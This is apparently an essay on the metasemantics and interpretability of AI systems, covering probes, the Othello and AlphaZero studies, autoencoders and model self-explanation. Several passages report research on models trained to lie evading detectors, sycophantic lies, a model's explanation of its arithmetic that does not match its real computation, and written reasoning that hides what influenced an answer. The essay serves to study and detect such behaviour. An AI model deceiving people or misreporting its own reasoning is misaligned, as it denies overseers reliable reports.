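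Cappelen and Dever could reply that the doctors can already see the rulers, so they would learn nothing new. A better reply is that the principle chooses a theory for classifiers in general. A theory that reinterpreted every wrong output as a correct one about something else would rarely help us find out what we wanted to know. But if the principle applies to classifiers in general, it is hard to see why one bank's lending policy should matter.

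The same problem arises if an agency sells SmartCredit's outputs to two banks, only one of which refuses all speculators. If each bank's interests determine what the outputs mean to it, the label on Simon's file might mean "high risk" at one bank and the wider property at the other. If Simon then turns out to be a good risk, the label was wrong at the first bank and right at the second.

Some outputs mean different things to different users. Cappelen and Dever describe an invented program called Lockdown, which tells people whether it is safe to go outdoors. "Safe" is about Oslo when Albert runs the program there, and about Stockholm when Beth runs it there. But Albert and Beth run the program separately, whereas the banks receive a single output about one man. We could instead combine both banks' knowledge and assign one content, but then a third customer could change what the label meant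 for the first two. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about AI content have no predetermined answer, and that speakers and their communities have yet to decide them.

The principle may also assume what it is supposed to explain. The bank learns from the label that Lucie is high risk only if it takes the label to mean that. If we count what its staff actually come to know, no knowledge counts in favour of the wider property, because nobody at the bank has ever thought of it. The staff's existing interpretation would then largely determine which content the principle selects. We could instead count what they would know if they understood the label correctly under each candidate content. This avoids the circularity and allows for users who misunderstand an output, but we must still explain separately how they could find out what it means.

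### Contents that humans lack

So far, we could put all the candidate contents into words. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider a system whose contents we can't express. People in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It finds this factor in, for example, some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could name, but it might also fit our categories so poorly that we wouldn't know what to look for.

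Eklund doesn't count this content as truly alien. It resembles the meaning of Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed by then. Such a word might be very hard to learn, but it would still apply to things in the same way "green" does. A language would be more alien if it had nothing like names and predicates, or if its statements had no truth conditions. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, mainly because he thinks the arguments against them fail.

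An alien language can be hard to recognise from its appearance. "Mortal senile wise" looks strange as a sentence, but a community could use it to say that something is mortal, senile and wise. Conversely, a system could produce ordinary English sentences with unfamiliar contents. Cappelen and Dever point out that an AI system that outputs "Lucie is high risk" doesn't necessarily mean what we would mean by those words.

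Radical interpretation may not help here. It involves looking for beliefs, desires or knowledge that the system may not have, and it can match outputs only with contents the interpreter already has. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other approaches. One is to find a content of our own that plays a similar role. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, but someone who treated it as a report that the speaker was in pain would manage quite well.

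The other option is to learn the new content. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for the factor that the system found. If "gloobish" is just short for "has the feature this system detects", we have a label but understand the feature no better. If it stands for the feature itself, we share the system's content. People often learn words in this second way by deferring to experts, as Putnam does with "elm". But it isn't clear that we can defer in the same sense to a system that may know nothing.

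This makes Cappelen and Dever's earlier principle harder to apply. If we can never understand a content, assigning it to an output can't give us the knowledge the output expresses. A theory might still assign such a content if it did well enough with other outputs, but the principle would always give us a reason to prefer contents we can understand.

### Could content have been fixed differently?

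An AI system's outputs might also get their content in an alien way. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" could depend on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied text for its training, extracts and stores web pages. Almost anyone would find this odd, and we need a way to rule out theories that are merely silly. In another of their examples, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of the quartz crystals on its upper left side. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their contents differently from people.

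Cappelen and Dever answer Alex by comparing content to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so creatures without money or banks could have one if their bartering slowed down, but not if they all needed haircuts. Similarly, whatever fixes content has to do the job of content. If that job includes distinguishing situations where a statement is true from those where it is false, the crystals can't do it. But this answer requires some agreement about what content is for, and we may have less of that with a very alien system.

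Cappelen and Dever also argue that what fixes content could have been different. Externalists such as Kripke and Burge start from how we actually behave, for instance, that we let experts correct us. Cappelen and Dever say that if we had ignored the history of names and refused to be corrected, an internalist theory would have been true of our language.

Eklund replies that externalism could still be a necessary truth. A community might use "water" differently from us, for any liquid that fits a certain description, including XYZ. But its members might still need the right relations to their surroundings to have thoughts, or words with meanings, at all. Eklund allows that the details of how content is fixed could differ between communities. This position is compatible with most of what Cappelen and Dever say about AI, but not with a system whose outputs have content without any relation to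 the world outside it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Experiments can help show whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be detected in its network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that humans lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

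Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players didn't have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and searched for directions that were more strongly present in the continuations AlphaZero preferred than in those it rejected. They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They dropped another 27.1 per cent of those that remained because these weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

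Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

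| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's play | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice was surprising.

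Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, since it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the concepts to networks, they also trained other networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and those improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the chosen concepts and how much from studying AlphaZero's play in general.

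Even if the grandmasters did learn something specific to these puzzles, it may not have been AlphaZero's concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what their examples of a single concept have in common. This is the qua-problem again, since two players could find the same moves with different ideas in mind. The study also can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network.

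Chess players can at least compare their moves with AlphaZero's and see which work better. People trying to learn what "gloobish" means would start with some patients, a flock of birds and an area of high pressure as examples. They could test their guesses on new cases, but even if their answers matched the system's, they still wouldn't know whether they had learned its concept or a different one that had given the same answers so far.

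## What a network's internal states represent

Interpretability researchers face the same uncertainty whenever they label part of a network. Suppose they examine SmartCredit and find that the neuron whose output for Lucie began with 13,483 is most active for people who have paid late. If they label it "late payments", they assign it a content, although the bank told Lucie that a single neuron means nothing. The label may be wrong, because if young people pay late more often, the neuron might be responding to youth instead. It might also respond to late payments without affecting anyone's score.

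### Three conditions and a test for each

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science, where theories such as Shea's include versions of them, and offers them as part of a theory of representation, not a complete one.

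In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, we first need to know whether BERT's activations carry information about nouns and verbs. Researchers can train a probe on sentences in which they have already marked the nouns and verbs, and then test it on new sentences. In information theory, the information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

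I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

where H(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's average log loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the difference.

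*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that language models would face "no special barrier" to representing the world if carrying information about it were enough. But networks also carry information that they have no use for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites models whose activations encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

Harding uses an intervention to test whether a model uses the information that probes find. Researchers alter the activations so that probes become less certain about one property, while trying to leave the others unchanged. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the model was using the information that the subject is singular, removing it should bring the two verbs closer to 50 per cent each. If the model switched from "is" to "was" instead,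 the researchers probably disturbed something else. Finding no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the information, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

The third test looks at a mistake BERT has made about a sentence containing "waltzes". Researchers shift BERT's activations for that word towards those of a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. If the rating doesn't change, the mistake came from somewhere else.

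Harding includes the third condition because representations should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that representing something rightly or wrongly does not by itself explain success or failure, so a test for representation can omit the condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats it as redundant. They may be right that we can recognise a representation before we have found an error in it. But errors are still useful for testing a label, because the label predicts which corrections will help. Changing "waltzes" to a noun should correct BERT's verdict, while changing it from plural to singular should not.

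### A board that the network never saw

The best-known use of such tests is on the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, which are black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games of Othello. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the rules or a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. When they left out of the training data every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of possible games, the figure was still only 0.02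 per cent, so the model had not just memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did badly. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, did very well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later probed the same model with different labels. They used "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's, instead of "black" and "white".

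| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine or yours | not tried | 0.4% |

A simplified case shows why the labels matter. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of *m* and *t* with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, so Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was probably partly converting ownership into colour. It wasn't computing the whole board, though, because its error never fell below 25.4 per cent on a network with random weights.

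The model also uses this information. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, and then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. With it, they contained 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change. They added a multiple of the "mine" direction, *p*, to the activations *x*,

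*x*′ = *x* + α*p*,

and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

These experiments also bear on Harding's third condition. The researchers in effect gave the model a false board, and it predicted moves that were legal on that board but often illegal in the actual game. Harding's own test would start with an illegal move that the model predicts without any intervention. One would then find a square that the probe reads wrongly, correct the model's representation of that square, and see whether the predicted move becomes legal.

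The information condition doesn't settle whether the states are about colour or ownership, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other. The interventions favour ownership. Adding the same vector makes a disc count as black when Black is about to move and as white when White is, so "mine" describes its effect throughout the game, while "black" does so only half the time. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that use information only from every other move. This is unsurprising given the rules because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, working out which moves are legal requires knowing only which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

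"Belongs to whoever moves next" would be more accurate than "mine", because the model predicts moves for both players and doesn't play for either. Some predictions also seem not to depend on the model's representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the model often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards. But changing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, so the model may use both.

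### Probes for truth

If probes can read the state of a board, they may also be able to read which statements a language model represents as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for true and false statements, and found that the probes also worked fairly well on topics left out of their training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with Meta's LLaMA and then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

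| Statements in the test | Accuracy, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Facts about companies | 72–77% |
| Negated facts about companies | 43–56% |

After further training on the original versions of the scientific facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, the probes still reached only 53 to 60 per cent accuracy on the negated scientific facts, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training set.

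A probe is a trained classifier, so it can take shortcuts as the skin-cancer classifier did. Suppose a probe detects only whether a city and a country belong together. It will be right about "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", but wrong about both sentences once we insert "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found this pattern in the early layers of a newer Llama model (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). In those layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but when the statements were negated, the probes ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

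This helps to explain an earlier reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, *Truth is Universal*, which describes a classifier that is 94 per cent accurate on simple statements, including negated ones. The classifier uses two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction accounts for more of the difference between true and false statements in early layers, that the two are about equal in the layer used in *Truth is Universal*, and that the other direction accounts for more in later layers. But their probes became much less reliable when checking a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

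*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a method that looks only at the wording of the sentences. One set of probes, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, was trained on comparisons such as "Sixty is larger than fifty". Replacing "larger" with "smaller" in every sentence reverses which sentences are true, so a method that relies on the numbers mentioned should get all of them wrong. The wording method scored 0 per cent, while the published probes scored 7 per cent on a model with 13 billion weights and 55 per cent on one with 70 billion. After training on both kinds of comparison, the probes were 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where wording alone gave 49 per cent. These probes had clearly learned something more general than wording, but only because their training included both kinds of comparison, so the numbers mentioned no longer predicted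 which sentences were true.

Whether the result should be called "truth" depends on which other properties the tests have ruled out. Testing negated sentences can distinguish truth from words that go together, but not from widespread belief, because people who believe that Rome is in Italy also deny that it isn't. Ruling out widespread belief requires testing popular mistakes. Testing lies can distinguish what a model asserts from what it may represent as true, but detectors are still weak at this. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truth usually work on others, such as logical or fictional truth, but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together do work, so there seems to be a general direction for truth as well as narrower ones. However, changing the narrower directions had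 more effect on what the models wrote, so the general direction may satisfy Harding's first condition better than the second.

*Did You Lie?* tested several lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie. More capable models were easier to catch when a prompt told them to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when the models had learned to lie in training. So by 2026 researchers could use a model's middle layers to tell fairly accurately whether a simple factual statement was true, but they still couldn't reliably tell whether the model was lying.

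### How much the translation may do

The nonlinear Othello probe raised the worry that a probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. An unrestricted translation can do the same for a whole algorithm, which is why Sutter and colleagues could match any network to any algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces different activations. A powerful enough translation can then identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and choose replacement activations that lead to the required answer. The network would pass the usual intervention test even though it never followed the algorithm. Two small Pythia models that had failed to learn the task with names could still be matched to an algorithm for solving it.

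The proof shows only that such a translation exists. It may need perfect information about the network, and it may fail on inputs that the researchers didn't use to build it. In the experiments, the translation needed less complexity as training went on, and a linear one came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A simple translation is therefore some evidence that the network itself, rather than the translation, does the computation. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set a limit on complexity.

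Allowing only linear translations would block such matches, but it can mislead researchers who have chosen the wrong label. In 2022, a researcher who accepted only linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the Othello model had no representation of the board, because they were testing for the colour of the pieces.

### Putting activations into words

All these methods begin with a property that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder begins with the activations. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector *x* from a large stock of fixed directions, or features, *d*:

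*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

The numbers *f* measure how strongly each feature is present. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all these numbers are zero for any given input. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something recognisable.

Features can number in the millions, so researchers use language models to label them. In a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for single neurons, one model reads passages in which the neuron is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses only this description to predict how active the neuron will be in other passages. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's actual activity, the higher the description scores.

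Such a score tests whether a feature carries information, not whether the network uses it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed. The score also can't distinguish between two labels, such as "late payments" and "money trouble", if they describe the same passages. Features can also change from one autoencoder to the next. One autoencoder might have a single feature for the word "bat", and another might have separate features for the animal and the sports equipment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* reports that individual features may not recur when researchers train the autoencoder again, although the larger spaces that groups of features occupy can be quite stable. A label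 may therefore accurately describe a feature that is partly a product of the method.

One part of a natural language autoencoder describes an activation vector in ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The reconstruction score measures how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, and so how much of the information the text preserved. A high score requires text detailed enough to distinguish the vector from many others.

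Accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence that the text describes what the vector represents. If training rewards only reconstruction, the two parts could develop a private code in which "tea" means France. The second part would still reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but readers would misunderstand the descriptions. Requiring natural English makes this less likely but doesn't rule out subtler codes. The first part could also just repeat the input, and the second could work out what activations such an input would cause. We would then learn what input the network received, but not which information it was using.

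A description can also score well while omitting something important. Suppose the score measures how much of the variation in the vectors the rebuilt ones capture, and the difference between true and false statements accounts for 1 per cent of that variation. Descriptions that never mention truth could still score 99 per cent, even if the missing 1 per cent determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no". A description could also contain a false remark that barely worsens the reconstruction, and so barely lowers the score.

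An intervention would be a better test of the words. Researchers could change "France" to "Italy" in a description, rebuild the vector from it and put that vector into the network. If the network then output Rome as the country's capital and the euro as its currency, and its unrelated answers stayed the same, the word's ordinary meaning would fit how the network uses that part of the vector.

### States without a human name

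Some states may have no good description in words. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They separate identifying a state from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a state, measure it and predict the effects of changing it without being able to say what it represents.

Their invented example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. All of these involve an expectation that turns out wrong. But "overturned expectation" might only roughly describe what the feature responds to. This would be the case if the feature reliably ignored some overturned expectations and nobody could say which ones.

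Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that some properties of a network's activation states have no description. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an infinite set of possible activation states has more subsets than that, and each subset is a possible property. This shows very little about actual networks. The same argument applies to the infinitely many possible heights of a mercury column, but it gives no reason to think that thermometers represent anything strange. Real networks also have a finite number of states. *N* states have 2ᴺ subsets, and someone could in principle describe each subset by listing its members, though the list would usually be absurdly long. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these subsets have no meaning for the network, and that only experiments can show whether trained networks use any that people can't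 interpret.

Their point about method is stronger. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they usually judge a sparse feature by whether they can name it. They therefore mostly find familiar concepts, and we can infer little from this about how many unfamiliar ones there are. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching instead for states that recur reliably and have specific effects, but whose labels differ from one method to another.

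However, unstable labels could have a more mundane explanation. The state might mix several ordinary properties, or nobody might have thought of the right one yet. After Li and colleagues' experiments, the Othello model's states seemed to store colour in a complicated way, until Nanda and colleagues tried a different pair of everyday words. A state might also have definite effects but no definite content, in which case a new concept would have nothing to capture.

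### From features to propositions

Even a perfect label for a feature conveys less than a sentence does. Features for "dog", "man" and "biting" could all be active whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards propositions such as "it is hot outside". His central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

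A thought log would have to record how the parts of a proposition fit together and the system's attitude to it. A chatbot may have activations about a flat earth because a user believes in one, because it is writing a story, or because it is about to deny the claim. A truth probe addresses part of this problem, but researchers have to give it the sentence to assess, whereas a thought log would have to find the propositions itself. Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, but if a description includes "the earth is flat", we still need to know whether the network treats this as true or only as a topic of conversation.

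Chalmers considers both theories of content and engineering methods such as probing and sparse autoencoders. An entry in the log would be correct only if the system had an attitude with that content, so anyone checking the log would need a view of what gives the system's states their contents.

### Whether looking inside can reveal content

Cappelen and Dever hold that we can find AI content only by looking at external factors. The Othello model supports them up to a point. Swapping the letter and the number in every recorded move mirrors the board, so that C5 (third column, fifth row) becomes E3 (fifth column, third row). The rules and the starting position stay the same, so every legal game becomes another legal game. A club that used numbers for columns and letters for rows could therefore have produced exactly the same training data, and the same weights. The state that tracks C5 would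 then be about a different physical square, and no probe or intervention could reveal this.

The external facts leave other questions open. The games, the researchers' aims and people's use of the model would have been the same whether it tracked ownership, tracked colour or memorised sequences of moves. Only experiments on the activations could show which it did. Likewise, nobody could have learned from the training text that a probe in an early layer would respond to matching words and a probe in a middle layer to something closer to truth. Landau and Keren make the related point that if, as theories of function hold, a state's content depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, researchers have to trace that use.

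Cappelen and Dever could reply that they are mainly concerned with outputs. The prediction "C5" does seem to name the same square whether or not the model keeps track of a board, and their claim is much more plausible for outputs than for internal states. But Lucie also asked about neuron 13,483, and the bank's training records and lending policy are not enough to answer that question. Somebody would have to find out whether the neuron carries information about late payments, whether SmartCredit uses that information, and whether correcting the neuron's value improves the scores of people it is wrong about.

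Those tests would still need a standard for error. Suppose the bank's records list two late payments that Lucie never made, and the neuron is highly active for her. Its activity matches the records but not her actual payment history. Harding's conditions concern properties of a network's inputs, and Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to say how a network's states come to be about the world. The neuron's activity is an error if the task is to assess Lucie, but not if it is to summarise the bank's files, even though the activity and its effect on her score are the same in both cases.

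## How the output was obtained: causes, reasons and the system's own explanation

Even if Lucie knew that a neuron tracks late payments, she still wouldn't know why she got a score of 550. She asked which considerations had led to the score, and Cappelen and Dever give a practical and a moral motive for asking. She would like to know what to change before she applies again, and an explanation could show her that the bank hadn't treated her capriciously.

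### Three answers to "why 550?"

Suppose SmartCredit has a bug that takes 40 points off every application sent on a Sunday, and Lucie applied on a Sunday. The bug helped to cause her score, but it is no reason to think her a bad risk. Her low income may be such a reason, and it could justify a low score even if SmartCredit didn't use it. SmartCredit may have based her score on something else, such as the two late payments that the bank's records wrongly list. Those payments can't justify the score, because they never happened.

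Cappelen and Dever borrow an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez. Child obesity is a reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, but one government may have introduced the tax because its legislators owned shares in bottled-water companies. Philosophers call the first a normative reason and the second a motivating reason. Alvarez distinguishes both from an explanatory reason. When John punches Peter for betraying him, his motivating reason is the betrayal, a fact about Peter. The explanatory reason is that John knows about the betrayal, a fact about John. Similarly, SmartCredit's motivating reason might be that Lucie paid late, while the fact that one of its neurons carried this information would help explain the score. Cappelen and Dever leave open which kind of reason an explainable AI system should supply.

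They do hold that reasons require content. "Lucie paid late twice" can be true or false, and it can count against giving her a loan, but the number 13,483 can do neither. The output needs content too, because if 550 weren't about Lucie, there would be nothing to justify.

A list of calculations leaves out what the numbers represent, as the two-input loan classifier shows. Its sum for one applicant was 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2. Once we know that the first two terms come from her missed payments and her income, we can say that her missed payments counted against her three times as much as her income counted for her. The factory's classifier computes the same sum, but there the terms have nothing to do with missed payments or income.

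Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that their claim is controversial. Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon, for example, take normative reasons to be facts, which don't represent anything. On that view, Lucie's income could justify her score even if nothing in SmartCredit had any content. But SmartCredit could have *acted* on her income only if at least one of the numbers it used stood for it.

### Explaining oneself without knowing one's neurons

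People explained and justified their actions long before anyone knew about neurons. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we can explain what a system does without knowing its internal computational structure. They are tempted to go further and call such knowledge irrelevant. If it is, then trying to explain AI systems by studying their networks is a mistake, and "will never lead to the space of reasons".

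The first conclusion is quite secure for justification. A loan officer can justify a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, and we can check whether the debts are a good reason without examining the officer's brain. The conclusion is less secure for the reasons people act on. We usually take people's word for these, but according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), research on people's knowledge of their own mental processes has produced largely negative results. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned the pair's position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

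Nisbett and Wilson discovered this by comparing the choices with the positions, without examining anyone's brain. So we can sometimes catch a mistaken explanation without internal knowledge, but only if the stated process and the real one would lead to different behaviour in some situation that we can observe.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the outputs reveal little about how the model produced them. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Many people learn this method at school, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one.

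In the study, the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5", so the model has in effect memorised this entry of the addition table. Together, the two paths produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

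The researchers traced the paths using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for them made up of 30 million features, which are easier to label. They then graphed how these features affected one another as the model produced "95", removed the minor connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

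The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested these hypotheses with interventions. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to work out last digits, even when nobody has asked it to add numbers.

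The method leaves much unexplained. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the differences. It also copies the original model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, without explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The evidence that the model uses the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does nothing like carrying.

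If the graph is roughly right, the model didn't follow the steps in its explanation. The explanation still justifies the answer, because anyone can use those steps to check that 95 is correct. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding developed as training adjusted the weights, and nothing in this process required the two to match.

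This is a problem for the idea that internal structure is irrelevant. A model that carries the 1 and a model that uses the two paths both answer 95. Their mistakes might differ, since a bad estimate could lead to 85 or 105, but a model that rarely gets such sums wrong provides little such evidence. Researchers had to examine the model's internal workings to find out which considerations led to the answer.

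Cappelen and Dever could reply that "the sum ends in 5" is the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers, and that the researchers would need a theory of content to defend it. That seems right, but only experiments could show that the model has such a state and uses it, as with the Othello model's board. "The sum ends in 5" also counts in favour of the answer 95, so studying the network did find something that could be a reason.

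In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the process is closer to the explanation a person might give. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answers "Austin", and its graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route. "Because Dallas is in Texas" would therefore be a true but incomplete explanation of the answer.

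### Whether written reasoning matches the process

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Because a model's later words depend on what it has already written, this text can help cause the answer, not just describe how the model reached it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written text. The text must be both sufficient to determine the answer and necessary for it. Necessity is required because a model could answer directly from the prompt and also write a text that would have led to the same answer but had no effect on it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for this in earlier Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it, and found that the answer's dependence on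 the text varied substantially between tasks.

Other researchers plant hints, which works much like the experiment with the stockings. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they choose questions that a model answers correctly and then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, they take the hint to have influenced it. A second model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges this influence. The score is

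(answers changed by the hint, with acknowledgement) ÷ (all answers changed by the hint).

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the score is 25 per cent, because it leaves out the 800 answers that the hint didn't change.

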